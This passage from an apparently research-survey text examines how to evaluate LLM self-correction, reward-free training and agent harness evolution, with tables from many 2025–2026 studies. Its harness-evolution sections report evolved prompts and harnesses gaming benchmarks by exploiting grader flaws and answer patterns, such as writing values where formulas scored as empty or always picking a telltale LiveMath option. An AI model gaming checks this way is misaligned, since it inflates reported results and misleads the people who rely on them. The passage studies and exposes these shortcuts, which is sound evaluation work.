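They did compare revision with sampling, using 32 solutions per problem for each. A majority vote among independent attempts gained 7.4 points, while sampling 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting gained 10.5. This is better evidence than most papers on self-correction offer, but the comparison matches the number of solutions, not the number of tokens. A 32-answer vote by the answer-only model would be a stronger baseline, because that model's individual answers were slightly more accurate.

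### Later tests with the same control

The Gemini models in those experiments date from early 2024, and the code was not public. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt SCoRe and compared it with other training methods under identical settings. In the paper's own method, also called PAG, the model first judges its answer and revises only if it finds an error. Training rewards accurate verdicts as well as right answers. It doesn't credit earlier attempts with later rewards, which removes the incentive to give poor first answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over 32 samples per question.

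| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B, first | Change in points | Final | Llama 3 8B, first | Change in points | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | −0.8 | 52.4% | 28.7% | −2.1 | 26.6% |
| First answer only | 61.6% | +0.8 | 62.4% | 32.4% | 0 | 32.4% |
| Two attempts, no special stages | 62.1% | +1.9 | 64.0% | 33.3% | +2.1 | 35.4% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% | +2.0 | 63.9% | 32.0% | +3.2 | 35.2% |
| PAG | 62.2% | +3.0 | 65.2% | 35.1% | +1.6 | 36.7% |

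Every method that trained on two attempts beat answer-only training by 1.5 to 4.3 points, which agrees with the 2.6-point lead in the original experiment. SCoRe's special stages made no difference, though this result comes from the developers of a competing method. Averaging over 32 samples reduces the noise in the answers but doesn't measure how much the results would change with another training run.

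Jiang and colleagues also report that using PAG's verdicts to choose among several attempts gave better results than a majority vote. In Mirzaei's experiments, models of similar size that were not trained to correct themselves did worse than a majority vote when they picked their own best answer. Training may therefore improve judgement enough to reverse that result.

Collapse has also occurred in other settings. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. With plain two-attempt training, the model repeated its first program 46.9% of the time and improved only 3.4% of the charts. Adding an initial stage to train the second attempt on its own restored the ability to correct, much as SCoRe's first stage was meant to do. Answer-only training can also make a model worse at revising. According to *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), models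 trained this way gave the same wrong answer over several turns in nearly 70% of cases. A large revision gain over such a control may partly reflect harm from this training, which is another reason to compare final accuracy.

Trained self-correction may not carry over to cases where another model disputes the answer. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, had other models argue against a model's answers. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B kept the right answer 53.3% of the time before self-correction training, and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. Both SCoRe and answer-only training improved the first answers, but the models still gave up right ones about as often as before.

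Abbasloo and Cheng then trained a model to argue against its own answer, judge the argument and answer again. The training penalized dropping a right answer and refusing a valid correction equally. Against 11 leading models, this method cut the share of right answers the model gave up by an average of 25.3 points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma, compared with the other training methods. All the methods used the same questions and starting model, with three training runs each. However, the new method generates more text per training question, so it probably used more compute.

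### Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "wait, let me check", and continue. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied whether this further reasoning changes the outcome. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems and had another model mark every point where a possible answer appeared. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks.

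More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a first answer. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, while token use fell by 30%. Letting the model continue had therefore removed about a fifth of the errors present at that point. It is unclear whether using those tokens toward another independent attempt would have helped more. The method also counts only corrections made after the first complete answer, so it misses any made before that.

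After a model reaches the right answer, reflection can also lead it to end on a wrong one. *Know When to Stop* (2026) calls this "answer drift."

Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth, with 28 million tokens in every condition. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Changing the share of training examples with a successful correction, from none to all, did not consistently affect how often the models fixed errors. Two other models showed the same pattern after reinforcement learning, gaining 4.6 and 7.7 points on first answers and at most 0.3 from reflection.

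A reasoning model's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to correct itself. Still, its reflections may do more than those of a model that is only prompted to reflect. In *ReFlect* (2026), prompted reflection changed the course of one of 60 runs for a Qwen model and none of 60 for a Llama model. The one change replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer.

### Errors in a user's text and in the model's own

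A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't apply what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as one plus one equals three. In the other, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, and the model continued from there.

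Tsui's "blind spot" is the share of accuracy a model loses when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 20% when it is in its own reply, the blind spot is 75%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot on average, and some did better when the error was in their own reply.

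Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Words such as "wait" and "however" hardly appear in several common sets of training examples, but in two sets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 of them, respectively. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training.

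The researchers wrote or selected the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes. When Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when the same text appeared in a user's message. Missing knowledge could explain most of the remaining failures.

The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one. A model that always wrote "Wait" and changed its answer might do well on the benchmark and badly in practice. An auditor should add an equal number of right answers in both positions.

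The effect of "Wait" may depend on the model. Jeon and colleagues found that inserting it into a reasoning model's failed solution did little to redirect the solution, but giving an instruction in a new user message did redirect it. Their models already write such words often and had a fixed token limit, which might explain the different result. Both studies suggest that the position of a correction prompt matters, so researchers should use the same position for every method they compare.

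### Gains from rewards without information

Some developers train a model without any correct answers, using signals such as its confidence or the majority vote among its answers. In a 2025 post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, three of them about rewards based on a model's own confidence. Most of the papers reported scores for their starting models that were well below official or independently measured ones. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the starting model's score under a better evaluation.

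One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from several kinds of reward:

| Reward during training | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points |
| Agreement with the model's own majority vote | 26.5 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| Correct format only | 16.4 points |

Random rewards, which contain no information about correctness, produced four fifths of the gain that majority votes did. Without that comparison, the gain from majority votes would look like impressive self-improvement. The starting score was also low, at about 49%, whereas other groups measured about 64% for the same model. Measured from 64%, the gain from random rewards shrinks to around six points.

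In a LessWrong discussion of the post, a reader objected that a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score. The objection is fair because Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models, which they believed were unavailable. Their analysis shows that the papers' evidence was inadequate, but it does not show that the methods had no effect.

The type of model, as well as the settings, can cause a low baseline. A base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, only continues text. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that gave a wrong answer and then explained, in the style of a lesson, why it was wrong. Training can raise such a model's score by teaching it to state its answer plainly.

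Researchers can even load the wrong file as the starting model. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), an early analysis used the model from the previous round of training and showed a 40-point gain on AIME 2025. With the right version, the gain was 1.46 points. Most of the benchmark scores had matched, so only the recorded file path revealed the mistake.

### Why Qwen models made random rewards look useful

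Part of the answer may be that the models' training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports signs that Qwen2.5's training data contained widely used mathematics benchmarks. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

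Contamination may not fully explain these gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and gains from random rewards have also appeared in other model families. Another explanation is that the training algorithm reinforces whatever the model already tends to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO, a common algorithm, on a choice between two options with equal average rewards. The model drifted towards the option it had preferred before training. If a model's usual approach to mathematics is good, this drift raises its score without teaching it anything about which answers are right.

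An auditor needs similar safeguards under either explanation. A test of a self-generated reward should include a random-reward control, at least two model families and questions written after the models' training data was collected. New questions matter even without contamination, because ordinary benchmarks can hide poor generalisation. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on a benchmark's training questions scored almost as well as models trained directly on its test questions, yet the models did poorly on different kinds of problems.

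### Learning from the model's own verdicts

Qi, Baby and colleagues compared self-generated labels with real ones more directly in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (ICML 2026). They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model wrote several solutions, judged each one repeatedly, and was trained to prefer those it had judged correct. In a version with a critic and revision, it was trained to prefer a revised solution to the rejected one before it. An oracle version used the true answers instead of the model's verdicts.

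| Model | Before training | Own verdicts, one round | Own critique and revision | True answers, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 4B model gained almost ten points without seeing any correct answers, but the gains nearly stopped after the second round. Qi and colleagues report 44.1% after three rounds, which is the best result from four settings for how confident a verdict had to be. Averaged over the four settings, accuracy was 39.6% after one round, 42.2% after two and 42.4% after three. A final round with true answers raised accuracy to about 53%.

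Training on easy puzzles and then harder ones brought the 4B model to 44.8% with its own verdicts and 53.3% when the last stage used true answers. Qi and colleagues describe a lasting gap of 8 to 13 points, but that range compares every self-training method, including those with less training, with the best oracle result. When each method had one round, the gap was about four to six points.

For the 12B model, critique and revision came within 0.8 points of training on true answers, about the size of the variation between runs. However, training on true answers added only six points for this model, compared with almost 16 for the 4B model, so the gap to close was smaller. The revision method also used much more computation to prepare its training data, and the version trained on true answers didn't include revision. A fairer test would give both versions the same revision procedure and computing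 budget, and change only the source of the verdicts.

Gains on ordinary mathematics benchmarks were small. The 4B model's score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Pass@32 on the puzzles was largely unchanged, which suggests that self-training made the model more likely to give answers it could already reach. A majority vote by the untrained model might achieve some of the same improvement, although training has the advantage of using extra compute only once.

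### Which trained gains pass the controls

Under the answer-only control, training models to make a second attempt still improved mathematics results by a few points in three fairly small or old models. Training models to keep right answers when challenged helped much more under the same control, in two model families, though this involves responding to outside criticism rather than unaided revision. Self-training on logic puzzles improves on the starting model, but its best result still lacks a comparison at equal training compute.

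No study here lets the answer-only model spend as many tokens on sampling and voting as the self-correcting model spends on revision. That experiment would show whether training for revision is a better use of compute than training for good first answers and sampling several of them. It would be most informative on current frontier models and on programming, where SCoRe's gain from revision was almost three times as large as on mathematics.

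## Test agents that rewrite their own prompts and code

Harness evolution improves an agent by changing the text and code around the model rather than training its weights, so developers can read and undo each change. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this route as typically faster and easier to reverse than retraining.

In the harness-evolution loop, a proposer model sees how the harness performed on a set of search tasks and rewrites it, and the system keeps the versions that score higher. The proposer may be the model that attempts the tasks or a stronger one. A change can be as small as one sentence in a prompt or as large as a program that decides when to call the model.

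This loop can repeat several faults described in earlier sections. The scores usually come from the benchmark's own tests or answers, so oracle labels guide the search. If developers report the final result on the same tasks they used to select the harness, its score will be partly due to luck. The proposer can also add retries or a majority vote, in which case the new harness does better partly because it uses more compute. But a harness can be reused, unlike a revised answer, so a search that takes a lot of compute can still be worthwhile if the improvement carries over to new tasks.

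### Evolution against repeated attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, published in July 2026, compares harness evolution with simpler uses of the same budget. The researchers used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method began with a harness that offered only a command line.

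Each method got five attempts per task. Parallel sampling made them independently. In sequential refinement, each attempt drew on a summary of the one before. Harness evolution used five successive harnesses, each shared by all the tasks. A fourth method, harness scaling, rewrote the harness separately for each task. The table shows average percentages for the three models over two runs.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
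|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt. The largest loss was for GPT-5.4, which fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

Parallel sampling's clear lead on pass@1 with tests comes from an uneven comparison. Its five attempts use an unchanged harness and should each succeed about 67.6% of the time, so its 82.0% score must already reflect using the tests to choose among them. On pass@5, which credits every method for any success, refinement leads harness evolution by 8.1 points. Harness evolution's pass@1 score still suggests that the search made a single attempt only 2.1 points more likely to succeed.

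Comparing methods at an equal budget on the tested tasks could be unfair to a harness that people will reuse many times. The researchers therefore evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose among them on ten others and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Each of the 34 tasks is worth 2.9 points, so this result rules out a large gain but not a small one. The researchers also limited the evolution method to one attempt per task with each harness and switched off a component that searches for existing harnesses elsewhere, so a longer search might have done better.

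### Games that reward new tools

A new harness may have little to improve on Terminal-Bench, since a command line and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that the models can solve. The researchers therefore tried ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human's. Both methods had 2,000 actions, but one kept a fixed harness while the other could rewrite its harness during play.

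| Average score on 25 games | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Agent can rewrite its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent can also rewrite its skills, tools and other code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Full rewriting raised Opus's score in 19 games and lowered it in four, and raised Terra's in 18 and lowered it in six. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, splits at least this uneven would occur with a probability of about 0.003 for Opus and 0.02 for Terra. On five longer games from the EdgeBench benchmark, the gains were smaller, at 6.4 points for Opus and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

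These gains do not depend on a hidden answer key, because the games provide feedback during play. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adapt to a long, unfamiliar task by writing its own tools, but each harness served only one game, so it doesn't test whether those tools would help elsewhere. Newer models may also have little left to gain on these games, since Claude Opus 5 has reached perfect scores on all 25 with the version of the harness that lets the agent rewrite its memory.

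### Splitting a gain by its source

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, propose a way to divide a gain between overfitting, extra compute and everything else. Suppose the original harness scores A on the search tasks and the evolved harness scores D. The researchers also test two further versions. The original harness with as much compute as the evolved one uses scores B, and the evolved harness with its benchmark-specific shortcuts removed scores C. Then

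$$T = B - A$$

$$O = D - C$$

$$G = C - B$$

T is the gain from extra compute, O is the gain from overfitting, and G is the rest of the total gain.

One example used Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. The evolved harness solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks than the original, a gain of 27.1 points. It also made 1.44 times as many model calls, so the researchers gave the original harness three attempts per task instead of two, and it solved about three more tasks. The evolved harness warned the model when a patch looked large, because successful patches for the search tasks had been short. Without that warning, it solved about three fewer tasks. The remaining seven tasks, or 54% of the gain, came from changes such as telling the model when an edit had not altered any file.

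An AI agent did most of this analysis, and people checked how it matched the compute and which shortcuts it removed. Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 21 of which had significant gains. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%. Averaging their published percentages by benchmark gives a less uniform picture:

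| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household text games) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (varied creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On CREATE, which rewards long lists of varied answers, one evolved harness called the model 20 times per question. SWE-bench has the clearest remaining gains, but G is only an upper bound on real improvement. Two of the three SWE-bench harnesses with a remainder of 100% did worse than the original harness on held-out tasks.

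Undetected shortcuts and luck could each explain some of that reversal. The search chose each harness for its score on the 48 search tasks, and the significance test used the same scores. The method has no separate term for this selection effect, so the remainder includes it.

### Shortcuts that carry over to new tasks

In one ALFWorld run, Claude Opus 4.8 evolved a harness for a very small Qwen model. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and stopped calling the Qwen model. It listed where 47 kinds of object are usually found and included fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. This program completed every game used in the search and 93.3% of the held-out games.

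Whether that counts as overfitting depends on the claim. The program plays new ALFWorld games well, but its score is not evidence that the Qwen model became a better agent, because the model did not contribute to it. Opus may also have written much of the program using what it had learned about the benchmark in training.

LiveMath has a simpler shortcut. Some of its questions include an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option was the right answer in all 21 search questions and all 53 test questions where it appeared. All three search methods found the pattern. One evolved harness scored 100% on those 53 test questions and 31% on the other 71.

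*Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts tied to particular tasks, which fail on new ones, from shortcuts that work across the whole benchmark. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can't expose the second kind. The paper recommends keeping the held-out tasks but also changing the test's protocol, then measuring how much of the gain disappears.

Choosing the final harness by its score on separate validation tasks helps only partly. Ding and colleagues compared this method with choosing by the search score in 16 cases. It raised the held-out score in ten and lowered it in six. The average benefit was 8.5 points on SWE-bench but only 0.8 on LiveMath, where the validation questions had the same flaw.

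A rule that suits the search tasks can also do harm elsewhere. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes an evolved harness for making programs run faster. The harness checked each change before the agent could submit it, but the check assumed that the code was in a particular location. In some test tasks it wasn't, so the harness blocked submissions regardless of their performance. On held-out tasks, the evolved harness achieved an average speed-up of 1.281 times, compared with 1.442 times for the unevolved harness.

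### Large gains from a single sentence

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined the largest gains from evolved prompts and skills on 12 benchmarks. They read the evolved text one instruction at a time, chose the rule that seemed most responsible for the gain and added only that rule to the original prompt. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with gains above three points, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

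The rule often worked around a flaw in the grading. On SpreadsheetBench, for example, the grader read every formula as an empty cell. The evolved text told the model to write finished values instead, which raised its score without making it any better at spreadsheets. On AIME 2025, the grader accepted only a bare whole number. The researchers then repaired the graders and scored the same prompts again. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna:

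| Benchmark | Original | Evolved | Original plus one rule | Original, repaired grader | Evolved, repaired grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 35.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 69.4% | 75.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.5% | 51.0% | 69.3% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 73.1% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| HotpotQA | 51.2% | 57.9% | 63.8% | 83.8% | 89.2% |

Across the benchmarks with repaired graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The evolved prompts contained real information about how the grader worked, but anyone could have added it to the first prompt, as with the missing instruction to use every word in CommonGen-Hard.

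Some gains survived. On HotpotQA, 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair, because the evolved prompts improved the agent's searches. On HoVer, which tests whether Wikipedia articles support a claim, the researchers found no flaw in the grading, and one rule recovered less than half of the gain for two of the three models. On SpreadsheetBench, the existing prompts kept a gain of about six points, but when the researchers reran evolution with the repaired grader, three of four new attempts gained at most 1.9 points.

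### How many runs a comparison needs

Smaller gains are difficult to tell from chance because two things vary. The same harness gets different scores when researchers test it again, with a standard deviation of σ. Repeating the whole search also produces a different harness, and the true quality of these harnesses varies with a standard deviation of τ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two evolution methods at the usual 5% level, the number of complete runs per method must be at least

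$$N = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\tau^2+\sigma^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

when researchers score each resulting harness or prompt once.

Zeng and colleagues estimated both kinds of variation from 1,030 independent runs, which covered seven methods, six models and four benchmarks. They also collected 171 published comparisons, in which the new method led its best competitor by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, the typical standard deviation of a single run was about 4.1 points. Detecting a 3.4-point lead there therefore requires 2 × 7.85 × 4.1² / 3.4², or about 23 runs per method. The median for SpreadsheetBench was only five runs.

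None of the published comparisons reported a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one run. In a simulation with one run per method, the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench came first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% if the winner were picked at random.

Testing each result many times usually takes less compute than repeating the search. It removes most of the noise from testing (σ) but leaves the variation between searches (τ). On Terminal-Bench, it would cut the number of runs needed from 23 to about three. On ALFWorld, the number would fall only from 19 to nine, because the searches vary more. One run on Terminal-Bench used about 43 million tokens, so 23 runs of each of two methods would take about two billion.

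However, repeating runs does not add new tasks, so supporting a claim about terminal work in general would require testing more tasks than the 53 from Terminal-Bench that Zeng and colleagues held out.

### An agent that never changed

Researchers can also measure the noise by repeatedly testing an agent that never changes. In *Trace Evolution Bench*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with a DeepSeek model, running three series of four passes on 40 held-out programming tasks. The score varied by 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points within the three series, and in each it happened to be lower on the last pass than on the first.

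For each evolution method, Li and colleagues subtract the change in the unmodified agent's score from the method's gain. They count the result as an improvement only if it exceeds the range of scores in the matching series. Seven of nine DeepSeek results passed this test, but only three comparable results with the GLM and MiniMax models did. No method passed in every series for all three models.

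The control is sensible, but four passes are too few to make it precise. The nine DeepSeek agents gained 4.4 points on average, and subtracting the unchanged agent's 6.7-point loss raised that average to 11.1. The correction is right if a change in the model service lowered every agent's score, but if the unchanged agent's score fell by chance, more than half of the corrected gain is due to chance. Without the subtraction, only three of the nine gains exceed the range.

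Self-improvement can make results less predictable. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compares web agents with and without a memory they build from experience. The memory increased variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases. It also did not consistently improve on a newer baseline agent without memory, which already outperformed the memory-based agents in earlier papers.

### Finding the better candidates

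Zeng and colleagues argue that the proposer often writes useful changes but the selection step misses them. They had a model write 100 "skills" (short documents of advice for an agent) and tested each one 16 times on ten new Terminal-Bench tasks. The success rate was 49.2% with a randomly chosen skill and an estimated 61.8% with the best skill for each task.

Much of that rise would have appeared even if all 100 skills had been equally good, because some would have scored higher by luck. The researchers estimated this effect and found that the actual result was about 3.3 points higher, which is the better evidence that useful candidates exist. They also report that the best single skill scored 8.3 points above the average across all ten tasks. This adds little evidence, because with 160 attempts per skill, the luckiest of 100 equally good skills could be expected to lead by up to about ten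 points.

When the selection step used one attempt per task, it picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Language models that read the whole transcript were right 45% to 49% of the time. Over repeated rounds, these mistakes make scores appear to improve. In 16 Terminal-Bench runs, the scores recorded during the search rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the method and model. When the researchers retested the same prompts and skills with eight attempts per task, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

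More attempts per candidate should improve selection. Zeng and colleagues also suggest checking intermediate behaviour, such as whether the agent runs a test after editing a file. The results of these checks vary much less than final success, but an agent that passes more of them doesn't necessarily solve more tasks.

### Improvement against new opponents

The strongest evidence of lasting improvement comes from board games. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let agents play training games, study the results and update a store of notes and programs. The model's weights stayed fixed, and each game began in a fresh conversation. After each of 20 updates, they tested the agent in games whose moves and results it could not learn from.

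| Agent and game | Held-out score before | Held-out score after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, hard chess | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, hard chess | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, Go on a small board | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hex | 40% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Go on a small board | 40% | 10–25% |

The later chess scores are averages over the last five checkpoints, so they are more reliable than the starting scores, which come from 12 games each. Several other models hardly improved, and a few got worse. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained more against stronger Hex opponents than against the usual ones. Claude Fable 5 rose from 0% to 50% against stronger Go opponents.

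In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves. After it failed to win from winning positions, Fable changed how the engine handled repeated positions, which can end a game in a draw. Like the ALFWorld program, the engine does some of the model's work. But it searches through legal moves instead of relying on a pattern in the benchmark, and Fable wrote it without a stronger model's help.

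Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the benefit of experience from that of extra compute. A model might have written an equally good engine without playing any training games. A control could give the model the same budget to write and revise programs but no game results. Without that control, the experiment supports the claim that agents can build lasting tools but does not show how much they learned from playing.

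Improvement also depends on the model. In NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to 6,000 over 40 updates, while the other five agents' scores did not reliably rise. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) also found no gain on NetHack when a weaker DeepSeek model rewrote its own harness. The same method raised progress by 15 to 39 points in four easier games and scored 98% and 100% on unseen tasks from two parts of a puzzle game.

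Zhou turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning during play but left it on for rewriting the harness. The evolved harness may therefore have supplied some of the reasoning the model would normally do while playing. Running both harnesses with reasoning on during play would show how much of the gain remains in ordinary use.

*Raven* (2026) reports gains outside games as well, with evolved harnesses improving Qwen3.6-27B's held-out pass@1 on seven benchmarks, including programming, mathematics and professional tasks. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, who used a different search method, the same model's score on held-out SWE-bench tasks fell. This suggests that the search method matters, although a small test set could also explain part of the difference.

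### Losses, costs and a fair test

An average success rate can hide tasks that the new harness no longer solves. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 evolved agents and their original versions eight times on every task. Each evolved agent solved some tasks that its original never solved, and failed every time on others that its original solved at least once. In one case, the average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though the agent lost ten tasks. Some of this turnover would also occur if the original agent ran eight more times, so rerunning the original is a useful control for claims about lost abilities.

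Ten of the 16 agents had a higher success rate than before on tasks kept out of the search. Of the 11 agents with a higher success rate on the full benchmark, eight cost more per attempt. An agent that costs more per attempt can still save money if it needs fewer attempts. On a set of banking tasks, one evolved agent solved 56.7% at least once in four attempts, while the original solved 54.6% at least once in eight attempts, at a higher total cost.

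The search itself also costs money, but developers pay for it only once. If the search costs E, and the evolved harness costs c₁ per task while repeated sampling costs c₂ for the same success rate, the search pays for itself after

$$\frac{E}{c_2-c_1}$$

tasks. A $200 search that saves 50 cents per task breaks even after 400 tasks. Testing can cost far more than searching. In *BOXBOX*, evolving the harness cost about $200, while three long runs on each of 50 test tasks cost about $3,700.

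An auditor should compare the evolved harness with at least two versions of the original, one given the same compute per task and the other given any general instruction the search discovered, such as the required answer format. The search should run several times from the same starting point, with a fixed rule for choosing the final harness. The auditor can then freeze each final harness and test it on a different benchmark of the same kind of work. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes this last step, testing the fixed model and evolved harness on benchmarks that were not used in the search. A harness that depends on one benchmark's answer format or file locations should lose its advantage on another, while better handling of failed edits should still help.

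## Set the evidence required for safety claims

The checks so far establish whether a gain is real and what produced it. The amount of evidence a claim needs also depends on what people will do if they believe it. Overstating a gain on school arithmetic misleads other researchers, but overstating a safeguard can lead a developer to release a product it would otherwise have held back.

### How the cost of an error depends on the claim

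A developer may argue that a model's replies are safe to rely on because the model reviews them. If tests overstate the gain from that review, they give people false reassurance, and people may drop a human check that was catching the errors. Strict controls are the right response because hiding the answer key, improving the first prompt and using an outside judge all expose a weak safeguard before anyone depends on it.

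A claim about whether a system has reached a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network, needs to be tested differently, on the whole system, including its tools, its checkers and the compute its users can afford. In the graph-colouring experiments by Stechly and colleagues, the 1% score accurately measured GPT-4 reviewing its own answers, but not GPT-4 working with a reliable checking program. Someone attacking a network often has a reliable checker too, because they can see whether an attempted break-in worked. An evaluator who removed the checker to make the test fairer could hide most of the risk.

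Controlling for compute raises the same problem. If 50 independent attempts perform as well as an elaborate self-improving agent, the claim that the agent improves itself looks weak. But the danger may be greater than it first seemed, because an attacker could get the same result with a simple loop.

A capability test should still control for gains that would not help an attacker, such as those from an answer key that exists only in the benchmark, a quirk of the grading software, or a lucky choice among many variants. Evaluators should therefore discount the part of an evolved harness's gain that Ding and colleagues attribute to overfitting, but not the part they attribute to extra compute.

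Overestimating how much AI is speeding up its own development could lead governments to halt useful work, and underestimating it could leave them with rules designed for a slower pace. Evidence that progress is fast is not enough to show that AI is the cause.

### The published checklists

Kamoi and colleagues provide two checklists, one for papers that report successful self-correction and one for papers that report failure. They mark each item as required or recommended.

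For every positive claim, researchers have to state which research question it answers and what kind of procedure they tested, and the procedure may not use oracle labels. If the method involves fine-tuning, they also have to report how many annotated examples and how much computation it took. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the quality of the feedback directly, for instance by how accurately it detects errors.

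The remaining requirements depend on the research question. They cover how strong the first attempt is, what tools and training it has access to, and how the method is compared with its rivals. For trained correctors, Kamoi and colleagues also recommend finding the smallest training set that works and testing whether the corrector can fix mistakes made by stronger models.

Critics have fewer requirements to meet. They must name the claim they are refuting, use strong correction prompts, and disclose any missing tools. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend, but don't require, testing with the tools that people would have in real use.

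The shorter list may be enough for research papers, but safety work often relies on negative results for reassurance. Before a release, a developer wants to establish that the model cannot do a particular thing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined a claim of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development.

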